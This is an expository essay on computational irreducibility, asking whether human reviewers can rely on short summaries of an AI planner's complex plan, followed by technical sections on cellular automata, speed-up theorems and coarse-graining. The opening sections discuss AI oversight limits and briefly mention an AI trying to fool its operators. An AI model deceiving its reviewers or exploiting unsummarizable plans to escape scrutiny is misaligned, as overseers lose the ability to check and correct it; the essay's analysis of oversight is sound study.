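# Computational Irreducibility and the Limits of Summarizing a Plan's Consequences

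## The argument that some plans cannot be summarized

A process is computationally irreducible if there is no way to find its later states with much less work than running it step by step. The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed the idea in the 1980s, after he found that very simple computer programs could produce very complicated patterns. Writers on artificial intelligence have since used it, among other things, in an argument about oversight. If an AI system proposes a plan too complex for people to follow in detail, whoever decides on it will rely on a short summary of its effects. According to the argument, some plans have no faithful short summary, because the only way to learn what they do is to simulate them in full.

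People are expected to decide from summaries because of a common picture of how to keep a powerful AI system under control. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a "genie", an AI that carries out one command and waits for the next, and a "sovereign", which pursues long-range objectives on its own. Either could have a preview function that gives people a description of what the system will do before it acts. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, lists the system's ability to ask its user questions before and during a task as an advantage of the genie design. Herd's *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* calls instruction-following the de facto aim of current alignment work, so the picture is more than a thought experiment.

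In *Superintelligence 15*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) gives two reasons against having a person read an AI's whole plan. If a person had to fully understand every decision the AI made, the work could become very slow, and AI systems supervised this way might lose out to those that weren't. The future is also big and complicated compared with a human brain or a short conversation, so any preview would have to leave most of it out.

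The *planner* is the AI system that proposes a plan and knows, or claims to know, what the plan will do. The *reviewer* is the person or group who must approve or reject the plan. A *consequence summary* is a description of the plan's effects short enough for the reviewer to read and use.

### The road-charge plan

Suppose a planner proposes road charges for a city of a million people. The planner divides the main roads into 4,000 stretches and sets a price for each stretch in each quarter of an hour, or 384,000 prices a day. In response, some drivers will leave earlier, some will take side streets or the bus, and a few will change jobs or move house. Each of these choices alters the traffic that other drivers face.

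The reviewer is the city council, and it receives two pages. Car journeys into the centre will become six minutes shorter on average, the charges will raise 90 million dollars a year, buses will carry a tenth more passengers, and households in the poorest fifth will pay about 40 dollars a year each. (The figures are invented.)

Every line of those two pages is *coarse-grained*, meaning that it describes groups, averages or large patterns. A *micro-level* description would cover every part of the system, such as each resident's location at each minute. Listing those locations for one day would take 1.44 billion entries, and a councillor reading one entry a second without stopping would need about 45 years to read them.

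The argument against relying on the two pages has four premises:

1. The plan acts on a system whose future nobody can find by a shortcut.
2. So no short description preserves the plan's effects.
3. The reviewer needs what the short description loses.
4. The planner is in a better position than the reviewer to know the effects.

If all four hold, the council is really voting on whether to trust the planner rather than on the effects of the road charges, because the two pages lack something the council needs and cannot work out on its own.

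The claim that there is no shortcut is plausible for some systems and plainly false for others. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum essay, contrasts astronomy with ecology. An astronomer can calculate the Earth's position relative to the sun millions of years ahead without working through the motion in between, but ecological systems often allow no such shortcut. A city full of drivers who react to each other looks more like the ecological case, though the resemblance doesn't prove that there is no shortcut. *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization*, an online research note, acknowledges that irreducibility is typically hard to prove rigorously, even for systems that seem to have it.

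The step to "no short description" is an inference, and whether it goes through depends on how much error the reviewer can live with.

The reviewer's need for the missing detail is easiest to see when a plan helps most people and badly hurts a few. Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, mentions a collective decision that is really good for 99% of people and really bad for 1%. In the example city, 1% is ten thousand residents, and their journeys can get much longer even as the average journey time improves. A summary can report this in one short sentence, such as "about ten thousand people will lose more than an hour a day," but that sentence doesn't identify them. If they are hospital cleaners on the night shift whose only bus is now full, the council would want to know, and a longer summary could include that. The argument needs a harder case, in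 which the identity of the losers depends on so many small interactions that no manageable description picks them out.

Grace raises a problem of selection that has nothing to do with computation. Someone has to choose which details go into the preview, and if the AI is wrong about what people value and does not know where, it has no reason to include the detail that would have made them object. On her account, a preview helps mainly when the AI knows that a feature of the future might bother people but is unsure whether it would.

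The bluntest statement of the planner's advantage over the reviewer is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky argues that an AI's output takes effect only through the real world, which is vast and only partly known to people, so nobody can inspect the output and tell whether the results will be good. He adds that a plan worth having from such a system would rest on facts its reviewers lack. He has in mind plans drastic enough to save the world and an AI that may be trying to fool its operators. The road-charge argument is more interesting because it assumes neither, so it would also apply to an honest planner with a modest proposal.

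This version of the argument also has a tension that Yudkowsky's lacks. If there is no shortcut for predicting the city's future, the planner can't use one either. It knows the effects only if it has run the full simulation with good enough data about a million people. Otherwise it is also guessing, though perhaps more skilfully. *The Control Problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, arguing that the outside world will always be too complex for an AI's finite hardware to measure and model completely.

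### Finding, stating and checking

The argument tends to conflate three questions: how much work it takes to find an outcome, how many words it takes to state it, and how much work it takes to check it. Any of these amounts can be large while another is small, as four claims about the city's transport illustrate.

| Claim | Finding it | Stating it | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journeys into the centre become six minutes shorter on average | Possibly a simulation of the whole city | One line | Before the launch, possibly another simulation; afterwards, a traffic survey |
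| What each resident would pay in a year if nobody changed their trips | Simple arithmetic, given the trip records | A million lines | The same arithmetic, or a sample of residents |
| Forty buses can bring every pupil to school by 8:30, on this timetable | Possibly a very long search | A few pages | Read the timetable and count the buses |
| No other set of prices raises as much money with less delay | A search through a vast number of price sets | One line | Possibly the whole search again, though a single better set refutes it |

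Irreducibility, as defined, concerns only how much work it takes to find a result. The average journey time may take as much computation to find as anything else about the city, yet it fits on one line. So the step from "no shortcut" to "no short description" needs further support. The argument ends with a similar step, from "the reviewer could not have worked this out" to "the reviewer cannot tell whether it is true". The bus timetable is a counterexample, because a reviewer who could not have worked it out can still check it.

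An example from Yudkowsky illustrates the difference, although he uses it for another purpose. He writes that people of the thirteenth century, if shown the correct design of an air conditioner, would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on laws of physics they do not know. That is true, but "the air comes out cold" completely describes the effect they care about, and they could check it by standing in front of the machine. The effects of road charges are harder to check, since the council would like to know the result before it introduces them, and some effects take years to appear.

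A second confusion is about why forecasts fail. A forecast can fail because of *missing data*, when nobody knows the starting conditions well enough, such as which residents are about to change jobs. It can fail because of *chaos*, when tiny errors in the starting state grow until the detailed prediction is worthless, even if the model is right. It can also fail because of the *amount of computation*, when the rules and the starting state are both exact but running the rules takes too long.

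A plan's consequences can be hard to summarize because data are missing, because the system is chaotic, or because working them out takes too much computation. Only the last of these has to do with irreducibility. A city probably faces all three problems, and a council that wanted a better summary would need to know which one was the obstacle, because a travel survey helps with missing data but doesn't make a year-long simulation run faster. The problems are easy to confuse. *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization* lists the roughly two-week limit on weather forecasts among the implications of irreducibility, but then explains the limit by the chaos of the atmosphere.

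### Wolfram's 2023 essay

Wolfram wrote his essay a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and most of what he says in it about irreducibility concerns the AI itself. He argues that rules written to stop an AI from ever doing anything bad cannot guarantee that it won't, because when a system's behaviour is irreducible, nobody can work out in advance everything that follows from the rules. Tests cannot guarantee it either. An AI that runs a country's infrastructure may pass every test, but people will learn what it does in a never-before-seen earthquake only when the earthquake comes. People can look inside the AI and see a few steps, but they would have to trace every step to find out what happened, and Wolfram expects no "simple human narrative" of why. The only systematic remedy he allows is to make the system reducible, which would prevent it from using the full power of computation.

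His warning was about AI systems that make fuller use of what computers can do. He did not think ChatGPT was computationally irreducible yet. He noted that in most neural networks data pass through only once, from input to output, and he judged that ChatGPT in practice did almost only "quite shallow" computation.

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) also apply the idea to this problem in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*. They reason that a generally intelligent AI must be able to carry out any computation, and that nobody can fully predict or control such a system from outside. They conclude that people should encourage a variety of competing AIs instead of hoping to align one perfectly.

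The argument about summaries places the irreducible process in the world on which the AI acts, rather than in the AI itself. Even if the planner were a short program that every councillor understood, the effect of its 384,000 prices on a million people would be no easier to foresee. A neural network that nobody understands could also propose a plan whose effects are easy to summarize, such as closing one car park on Sundays. Evidence that AI systems are opaque therefore does little to show whether people can summarize the effects of their plans, and progress in looking inside those systems would not settle the question either.

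Wolfram touches on the outside world. He remarks in passing that guarantees fail when the system "(or its environment)" is irreducible, and he expects irreducibility in "societal dynamics", which he takes to mean that automation will never finish all the work there is. His passage on collective decisions comes closest to the road-charge case. He says the immediate effects of a choice may be fairly easy to work out, but nobody can state with certainty what its ultimate effects will be, good or bad.

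In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram argues that even when scientists have the exact rules of a system, working out what the rules imply can take an irreducible amount of work, for an AI as much as for a person. He tested this on a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which a fixed rule updates each cell at every step by looking only at nearby cells. He trained a neural network with about 800,000 adjustable numbers on 32 million examples of the automaton's behaviour, then showed it the first half of new runs and had it predict the rest. The network was basically right where the pattern was simple. Where the pattern was complicated, its predictions were often "vaguely right" with the details wrong, and small errors made everything after them worse. The experiment covered one network of modest size and one automaton, so it shows that this network found no shortcut, not that none exists.

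The 2023 essay also describes collective agreements, such as which side of the road to drive on, as a way to make the world easier to compute. Cars with enough computing power could weave around each other on both sides without such an agreement, but people would struggle to follow what was going on. Whether a plan's effects can be summarized therefore depends partly on how the plan is designed. The council could ask for three price zones and two times of day instead of 384,000 prices, and accept somewhat worse traffic in exchange for a plan it can understand.

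### Forecasts without the detail

One objection to the argument is that people often forecast complex systems well, provided they do not try to predict every part. An engineer can predict the pressure in a gas cylinder without tracking any individual molecule.

Wolfram agrees with more of this than his warnings suggest. He holds that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", features that can be predicted with little computation even though the system's full behavior cannot. He also expects people to deal with a world full of AI systems much as physicists deal with matter, by measuring aggregate features and finding large-scale laws for them.

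Wolfram told the podcaster Joe Walker in an interview that any system of laws for AIs will have some consequence that nobody expected. A commenter on *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*, a forum post that reproduces the exchange, objected that social science and engineering also face countless variables, but people still estimate the expected value of different options. *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization* similarly says that the AI safety community has sometimes "overinvoked" irreducibility. It claims that AI systems are substantially predictable at the level that matters for safety analysis, but offers no evidence for this.

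The commenter has identified a weakness in the argument. A council choosing between road charges and a new tram line needs to compare the two, and a comparison can be sound even when both forecasts are rough. But the estimates people produce may still be bad, and the predictable features may not be the ones a reviewer needs. Wolfram's own example of such a feature is that the leftmost cell of a pattern will always be black, which is certain but useful to almost no one. In the city, the council can probably forecast the total number of trips on an ordinary Tuesday, but it may not be able to forecast whether the cleaners can get on their bus.

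## What computational irreducibility claims and what has been proved

The road-charge argument assumes that a plan can act on a system whose future nobody can find by a shortcut. The support for this assumption comes mostly from cellular automata, which are simple enough that one can define a shortcut exactly and, for some of them, write one down.

John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam introduced cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells, in the 1940s as a possible way to simulate self-reproduction in living things. In the simplest family, the elementary automata, the cells form a row, each cell is black (1) or white (0), and its next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, so a rule is a list of eight next colours, and there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Each rule is named after its list read as a binary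 number.

| Left, centre and right cell now | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre cell next, rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Centre cell next, rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Centre cell next, rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### Rule 90 and rule 30

Under rule 90 a cell becomes the exclusive-or of its two neighbours: black if exactly one of them is black, white otherwise. Call the starting colour of the cell at position x a(x), and write ⊕ for exclusive-or. After one step the cell at x is a(x−1) ⊕ a(x+1). After two steps it is

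a(x−2) ⊕ a(x) ⊕ a(x) ⊕ a(x+2) = a(x−2) ⊕ a(x+2),

because anything exclusive-or'd with itself gives 0. The two-step rule is therefore rule 90 again, with neighbours two places away instead of one. The same cancellation turns two jumps of 2 into a jump of 4, two jumps of 4 into a jump of 8, and so on. After 2^k steps, a cell is the exclusive-or of the two starting cells 2^k places to its left and right.

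Step 1,048,576 is 2^20, so finding a cell at that step takes one operation. Running the rule instead would require updating every cell that could influence the answer, which takes t² updates for t steps, or about 1.1 trillion here. Step counts that are not powers of two need a little more work. One million is the sum of seven powers of two, so a cell after a million steps is the exclusive-or of 2^7 = 128 starting cells.

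Rule 30 differs from rule 90 by an "or". Each cell becomes the exclusive-or of its left neighbour and the "or" of itself and its right neighbour. The terms no longer cancel as they do in rule 90, and two steps of rule 30 are not equivalent to one step of rule 30 at twice the distance. Started from a single black cell, the rule grows a triangle that is orderly toward its left edge and looks random elsewhere. The border between the two regions drifts left by about a quarter of a cell per step, at least over the first 100,000 steps.

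That measurement comes from *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019), which offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the column directly below the starting cell: whether it ever begins to repeat, whether black and white occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell takes at least on the order of n operations. The column does not repeat in its first billion cells, and 500,025,038 of those are black, but neither fact proves anything about later cells.

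The third question, about shortcuts, is modest. Running the rule takes on the order of n² updates, and a "yes" would still leave room for a method that takes only about n. For a million steps, such a method would cut the work by a factor of about a million. No shortcut was known when *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) appeared. When Wolfram announced the prizes in 2019, he had been wondering about all three questions for more than 35 years.

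People have wrongly assumed before that a computation had no shortcut. Until the 1990s, as Wolfram recounts, they thought nobody could compute the nth digit of π without computing all the digits before it. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to skip them. His method saves far less work than the trick for rule 90, since the effort still grows at least in proportion to n.

### Wolfram's claim

Wolfram first argued for irreducibility in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985). A physicist can predict a physical system faster than it evolves, he wrote, only by using a more sophisticated computation than any the system performs. But a computer is also a physical system, and it can find out its own future only by going through it. He concluded that if a physical system can act as a general-purpose computer, no general procedure can predict it faster than it evolves. He also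 offered the thesis that most chaotic systems are irreducible, including ones that cannot act as general-purpose computers, though he stated this as an expectation. In a caption, he describes the last four of seven pictured automata as "probably" irreducible.

Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* (2002) gives the commonly quoted form of the claim, that predicting an irreducible system takes almost as many computational steps as the system itself goes through. The book also measures how much computation a shortcut saves. For repetitive and nested patterns, it describes automata that find a cell's colour by reading the digits of its position. The number 1,000,000 has 20 binary digits, so these automata take 20 steps where direct evolution takes a million. Without a shortcut, the work grows with the number itself rather than with its digit count.

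The part of the 1985 argument about general-purpose computers has a rigorous counterpart. A *universal* machine can run any program. The time hierarchy theorem states that machines with somewhat more time can solve problems that machines with less time cannot. A method for running every program much faster on a universal machine would solve those harder problems in the shorter time, which contradicts the theorem. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, use this to show that no one can speed up a universal machine by more than a slowly growing factor, on the order of log² n.

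This is a real limit, but it applies to a universal machine over all the programs it might run. Some of those programs have no good shortcut. The proof does not show whether a particular program is one of them, and the hard problems it relies on were constructed for the purpose. To extend the limit to hurricanes, brains or cities, Wolfram needs a further claim, the Principle of Computational Equivalence: almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple can carry out computations as sophisticated as any other system's, even from ordinary starting conditions. He has not proved it. "It might not be true," Wolfram (2017) wrote in *A New Kind of Science: A 15-Year View*, adding that rule 30 might turn out to correspond to a fundamentally simpler computation than a hurricane does.

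### The definition by Zwirn and Delahaye

Wolfram's wording also needs to be more precise before anyone can prove things about it. Suppose "no shortcut" means that a program can reach row n only by computing exactly the rows before it. A program could instead compute every row with black and white swapped, then swap the colors back at the end. It would count as a shortcut under this definition because it never computes the true intermediate rows, but it saves no work.

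Zwirn and Delahaye define irreducibility so that such near-copies count as following the system. They work with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and with any function f that takes whole numbers to whole numbers. For an automaton, f(n) is the row after n steps, written as a number. The definition has three parts:

- A *step-by-step program* for f writes f(1), f(2) and so on, in order, on its way to f(n). Let T(n) be the time the best such program needs, where "best" means that no other step-by-step program beats it by more than a constant factor.
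- An *approximate step-by-step program* may write notes r(1), r(2) and so on instead. One fixed converter must be able to recover each f(i) from r(i), in a time that becomes negligible compared with T(i)/i, the average cost of a single step.
- The function f is *computationally irreducible* if every program that computes f(n) for all n is an approximate step-by-step program.

The theorem is that no program for an irreducible function can be faster than the best step-by-step program by more than a constant factor. By definition, any program that computes f produces the notes r(1), r(2) and so on as it runs. Adding the converter makes the program also write out each true value as it goes, which turns it into a step-by-step program. The enlarged program therefore needs time on the order of T(n). Because the n conversions together take a negligible fraction of T(n), the original program must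 also need time on that order.

So the definition requires more than the theorem proves. A system could in principle take as long to predict as to run and still not meet the definition, because some equally slow method reaches the answer through completely different steps.

Zwirn's follow-up, *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013), loosened the conditions on the notes after a reader, Serge Grigorieff, found a counterexample to an earlier version of that part. It also distinguished two kinds of irreducibility. A function is *strongly* irreducible if every program must compute its value without a shortcut for every n, and simply irreducible if every program must do so for infinitely many n. The weaker notion covers, for example, a function that has the values of a strongly irreducible function in the odd places, where they are as hard to compute as before, and a 1 in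 every even place. Zwirn counts this function as irreducible, so a system can be irreducible and still be perfectly predictable half the time.

Neither paper contains a proven example. Zwirn and Delahaye list candidates, among them rule 30, rule 110, the nth prime number, and 2^n written in decimal digits. The last can be ruled out, because squaring 2 ten times gives 2^1024 without computing most of the smaller powers. With fast multiplication, this takes far less time than doubling 1,024 times and writing out every result. Zwirn made the same point about squaring in 2013, for powers of 3, but still called a proof for the remaining candidates an open problem.

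Part of the reason is that proofs that no shortcut exists are rare throughout computer science. Such a proof has to rule out every possible faster program, including ones nobody has thought of. Wolfram acknowledges in the 2002 book that decades of work had established almost no firm lower bounds on the difficulty of computations. He gets around the problem by looking only at very small programs, where one can list every program of a given size and check which is fastest. In *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* he says that this yields many proofs of "restricted forms" of irreducibility. The restriction matters because a slightly larger program might still be faster.

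### Speed-up theorems

The *linear speed-up theorem* rules out defining an irreducible process simply as one that no program can compute any faster. For any Turing machine that takes time T(n), and any positive number ε, however small, another machine does the same job in time εT(n) + n. A machine that is a hundred times faster therefore always exists in theory, unless the job takes little longer than reading the input. This is why the theorem above includes the phrase "by more than a constant factor".

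Similarly, a programmer can replace an automaton's rule with a larger one that does several steps at once, but Wolfram points out that the larger rule is more complicated and may save no real effort. A programmer can also store the results for large blocks of cells and look them up, but Wolfram expects this to save effort only if some large blocks appear often enough.

The number of steps also depends on the machine. Zwirn and Delahaye calculate that a one-tape Turing machine needs on the order of n³ steps to run an elementary automaton for n steps, because its head has to move back and forth between the old row and the new one, while a two-tape machine needs on the order of n². The gain from adding more tapes is limited, since a one-tape machine can imitate any many-tape machine in at most about the square of the time. Irreducibility is therefore a statement about how the work grows with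 n on a specified kind of machine.

Blum's speed-up theorem of 1967 shows that some problems have no fastest program. For every program that solves such a problem, another solves it much faster. These problems are artificial, and Zwirn reports a widespread belief that no natural problem behaves this way. His definition refers to a best program, so he has to assume that the functions he considers have one.

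### Rule 110 and P-completeness

Nobody has found a way to predict rule 110 quickly either, and Matthew Cook proved that it is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row. In 2011, Zwirn and Delahaye called it the simplest rule known to have this property.

Universality leads to a more precise statement about prediction, which uses a class of problems called NC. A problem is in NC if a reasonable number of processors, working at the same time and exchanging data, can solve it in a number of steps that is at most a power of the logarithm of its size. If predicting an automaton is in NC, predicting a million steps takes roughly a few hundred rounds of parallel work instead of a million. Arithmetic on whole numbers is in NC, as Wolfram notes, and so is predicting automata like rule 90.

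A problem is *P-complete* if a single computer can solve it in reasonable time (the class P) and every other problem in P reduces to it. If one P-complete problem is in NC, then every problem in P is. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in P are not in NC, but nobody has proved it.

According to Wolfram, predicting any standard universal automaton is P-complete. This includes rule 110, given that it carries out computations without wasting too much time. Universality is not necessary for P-completeness. He cites a 1996 result by Cristopher Moore that predicting a three-dimensional automaton in which each cell takes the majority state around it is P-complete, although nobody had shown that automaton to be universal.

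Predicting rule 110 is P-complete, so it has no fast parallel solution if P-complete problems have none. There is no such result for rule 30, which Wolfram only suspects lies outside NC. The rule 110 result is also weaker than irreducibility in two ways. It concerns arbitrary starting rows, some of which encode difficult computations, so it does not settle the case of a single black cell. It also concerns parallel time, so it does not rule out a program that does the whole job on one processor in n^1.5 operations instead of n².

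Still, P-completeness concerns speed-up from parallel processing, the kind a city's modellers would most want. They can simulate each district on its own processor, but for a large speed-up they would also need a way to simulate next March before finishing February.

### Chaos, undecidability and incompressibility

Computational irreducibility is distinct from chaos, though the two are easy to confuse. In rule 90, changing one cell in the starting row affects cells one place further away on each side at every step, so an error in the starting row eventually causes errors in the forecast for distant cells. Yet rule 90 still has a shortcut, and Wolfram also says that chaos alone does not stop a system from having a formula.

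A standard example of chaos in textbooks is the map that takes a number x between 0 and 1 to 4x(1−x). Tiny differences in x roughly double at each step on average. But if x is written as sin²θ, the next value is 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ). After n steps the value is sin²(2^n θ), with no need for the values in between. (Zwirn and Delahaye list a version of this map among their candidates for irreducibility, but with a limited number of digits, and rounding at every step breaks the formula.)

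Undecidability concerns questions with no time limit, such as whether a pattern in an automaton will eventually die out or grow forever. Running the automaton for a billion steps may not settle the question, and for universal automata no procedure always gives the answer. Wolfram notes that a finite computation can always answer questions about a fixed number of steps, though it may take too long to be useful. The council wants to know about traffic over a fixed period, such as the next ten years, so undecidability does not rule out an answer.

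An object is *incompressible* if no program much shorter than the object can produce it. The first billion cells of rule 30's centre column look random, but they are highly compressible because a program of a few lines produces them all, though slowly. A written record of a billion coin tosses is almost certainly incompressible, but anyone holding it can look up toss number 700,000,000 at once.

Zwirn and Delahaye considered defining irreducibility by the length of each state's shortest description, and by logical depth, the time a computer needs to produce an object from its shortest description. They rejected both, partly because they wanted their definition to cover functions whose only values are 0 and 1. A single digit always has a short description and little logical depth, but working out which digit it is for every n might take as much work as running the whole process. These functions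 correspond to the city's average journey time, which may be hard to compute even though it is a single number.

### One plan, and a fast computer

The definition of irreducibility concerns a single program that gets every case right. As Zwirn and Delahaye point out, the fastest program for any one case just prints the answer. If a computer has already found the colour of rule 30's billionth centre cell, the next person can print "black" or "white" without simulating anything.

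A proposed plan is a single case, with one city, one set of 384,000 prices and one period the council cares about. A theorem about all possible n does not rule out a quick route to the answer for that case. If there is no shortcut, whoever finds the answer first has to do all the work. But the work has to be done only once, by whoever has the largest computer, and the result is then easy to pass on, so the council's difficulty would be deciding whether to believe it.

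A system can be forecast even if its computation has no shortcut. Irreducibility sets a minimum number of steps for a prediction, but it doesn't limit how fast a machine performs them. If a computer can simulate a year of the city's traffic in twelve hours, it runs 730 times faster than the city. It can simulate every day in order overnight and still give the council the model's prediction for the following summer in the morning. According to Wolfram, people in the 1950s and 1960s often discussed whether computer calculations could run faster than the weather, and they treated this mainly as a matter of better equations and measurements.

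A computer can simulate a city faster than real time only because its model leaves out nearly everything in the city, such as the engine of each car and the thoughts of each driver. A simulation of every atom would run far slower than real time. Wolfram's 1985 argument is strongest in that extreme case, where the simulation has to do everything the system does. The council's modellers would accept a much less detailed simulation. Whether their model leaves out something important is a separate question from whether its result can be computed without running every step.

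### Economies, ecosystems and societies

Wolfram's two main statements of the claim contain little direct evidence about systems of people or animals. In 1985 he listed physical systems in which one can build a universal computer: electric circuits, gases of hard spheres with obstacles, and networks of chemical reactions. He admitted that the constructions were arcane and that irreducible problems would be rare if they arose only in such constructions. He argued that irreducible problems are common, on the evidence that scientists in practice study many systems only by simulation or exhaustive search. In his 2002 book he derives the same expectation from the Principle of Computational Equivalence.

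The 1985 argument applies to a city, but it doesn't show that the city's average journey time is hard to predict. A city contains laptops, and a laptop is a universal computer (as long as its memory lasts), so the city contains systems with no general shortcut. This shows only that some questions about the city are hard, such as what the laptop on a certain desk will display after running a certain program for a year. The proof that Rule 110 is universal leaves the same gap because it depends on specially arranged starting rows, and the morning rush hour is not specially arranged to compute anything. Wolfram's principle is meant to close this gap, since it covers ordinary starting conditions, but he says the principle might not be true.

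Poor forecasts are also weak evidence of irreducibility. Wolfram mentions that from the early 1950s governments often used predictions from linear models to steer their economies, and that by the early 1970s people generally regarded these attempts as failures. Irreducibility would explain the failures, but so would bad data, a wrong model, or what Wolfram says was the usual explanation at the time, that there were too many disparate elements to handle. Linear models are also among the easiest to solve by formula, so their failure is not evidence of how much computation a better model would need.

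Zwirn and Delahaye's formal definition is also difficult in principle to apply to real systems, because it covers functions that have an exact value for every n. An automaton supplies such a function because its rule is fixed and complete. Nobody has a complete rule for an economy or a forest, and people sometimes change their behavior when they hear a forecast about themselves. Strictly speaking, then, a researcher can ask whether a model of a society is irreducible, but not yet whether the society is. If a researcher wrote a simulated city with fixed rules and found no formula or faster program that gave the same results, the simulated city would be in about the same position as rule 30. Decades without finding a shortcut for rule 30 have made one seem unlikely but have not ruled it out.

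## When a rougher description can be predicted

A modeller who leaves most of a city out of a simulation assumes that the omitted parts don't affect the rest. For a cellular automaton, this assumption can be stated exactly, and a computer can check it case by case.

Group the cells of a row into blocks of equal size. A *projection* is the rule that turns a micro-level state into a coarse-grained one, and so determines what to throw away. Here it gives each possible block a single colour. There are now two ways to reach a rough description of the future. One is to run the original rule on all the cells and project the result. The other is to project the starting row and run some simpler rule on the blocks. The coarse-graining succeeds if both routes give the same answer for every possible starting row. If A is the original rule, B the simpler rule, P the projection and N the number of cells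 in a block, the condition is

P(A applied N times to the row) = B(P(row)).

One step of B stands for N steps of A. If the condition holds for one step of B, it holds for any number of steps, because it applies again to the row that A has just produced. Someone who only wants to know about the blocks can run B from the start and ignore the cells.

In 2004 the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld used this condition to answer Wolfram in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. If a system is irreducible, nobody can skip ahead to its exact future state. But they pointed out that scientists seldom want the exact state, and asked whether a rougher version of the system might still have a shortcut.

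### Rule 146 in blocks of three

Rule 146 makes a cell black (1) if the three cells above it are 111, 100 or 001, and white (0) otherwise. Its patterns look random, and Israeli and Goldenfeld thought it might be irreducible. They cut the row into blocks of three cells and marked a block 1 only if all three cells were 1. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 the step before.

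Starting from the nine cells 111111000, one step of rule 146 gives 1111010. The outermost cells are missing because their outer neighbours are unknown. A second step gives 11000 and a third gives 010. This is the new middle block, and its mark is 0 because it is not 111. On the shorter route, the starting blocks 111, 111 and 000 are marked 1, 1 and 0, and applying rule 128 to those marks also gives 0.

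The two routes agree for every other starting row too. Suppose three neighbouring cells are 111 after one step. Each must come from 111, 100 or 001, and the three windows overlap. The window after 001 is either 010 or 011, and both give 0. The only window that can follow 100 and give a 1 is 001, and the window after that gives 0. So all three windows must be 111, which takes five black cells in a row. By the same reasoning, five black cells need seven in the row before, and seven need nine. The middle block is therefore black after three steps exactly when all nine cells were black at the start, which is the result of applying rule 128 to the three blocks.

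No simpler rule exists for rule 146 when cells are grouped into pairs and each pair is marked 1 if both cells are 1, and 0 otherwise. The starting strings 001100 and 011100 both project to 0, 1, 0. After two steps, the middle pair is 11 for the first string and 00 for the second. A simpler rule would therefore have to turn 0, 1, 0 into both 1 and 0.

With blocks of three, rule 128 has a third as many cells to update and takes a third as many steps, which cuts the work to a ninth. Rule 128 doesn't have to be run at all, though, because after t steps a block is black only if it and the t blocks on each side of it were all black at the start.

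### The search through 256 rules

A block of N cells has 2^N possible states, and a projection onto two colours marks each state 0 or 1. Leaving out the two projections that give every block the same colour, there are 14 projections for pairs, 254 for blocks of three, 65,534 for blocks of four and more than four billion for blocks of five. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried every projection for blocks of up to four cells, looking for cases where the simpler rule was also one of the 256 elementary rules. They also ran a second search that allowed the simpler rule more colours. They began by merging two blocks into one colour, and whenever the condition failed, they merged the blocks that had caused the conflict.

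Together, the two searches found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and the versions with black and white swapped. The failure on rule 30 matters because that rule is the standard candidate for an irreducible process. Israeli and Goldenfeld did not know whether the searches failed because their computers were too slow or for some deeper reason.

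Israeli and Goldenfeld leaned toward slow computers, for reasons they set out in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006). The table of next states for large blocks is enormous, but the original rule's eight entries generate all of it, so it has many regularities that a projection can use. With blocks of two, about a third of the elementary rules had a valid projection onto two colours, compared with about one in 16 million four-colour rules picked at random. From further experiments of this kind, they concluded that almost every automaton has a coarse-graining at some large enough block size, but they did not prove it.

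Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended the search to blocks of seven on an ordinary laptop. Trying every projection at that size would take more than 10^27 years at a millisecond each. Their program instead colours the blocks one at a time and abandons a partial projection as soon as the condition fails. They found 56 new reductions from one elementary rule to another, or 26 if mirrored and colour-swapped versions count once. All 56 appeared at blocks of five or six. The 16 rules with no known coarse-graining still had none. The program looked only for reductions to another elementary rule, with blocks of up to seven, so rule 30 might still have a coarse-graining with more colours or larger blocks. Song and Grochow point out that nobody has a method for proving that a rule has no coarse-graining at any size.

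*Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) uses coarse-graining to pick out the interesting parts of an automaton's history, not to find shortcuts. It merges blocks according to how often they occur, so a small pattern that crawls diagonally across a grid can shrink to a single moving cell.

### Irrelevant and relevant information

Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish two kinds of information that a projection can discard. Information is *irrelevant* if it makes no difference to what the original system does later. Rule 146 has 64 possible blocks of six cells. In two pairs of these blocks, both members lead to the same result after six steps, whatever surrounds them. Merging each pair leaves 62 colours without changing the long-run behaviour.

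Information is *relevant* if it changes what the system does later but the projection hides the change. The reduction from rule 146 to rule 128 discards relevant information. Replacing one block that contains a white cell with another such block can change the pattern over a region that keeps widening indefinitely, yet the coarse-grained history stays exactly the same.

Suppose the council's summary reports how many cars are parked in each car park. Which hand a driver uses to pay is irrelevant, but it matters which of two drivers gets the last space. The one who misses it may arrive late, lose a job and move away, even though the number of parked cars is the same either way.

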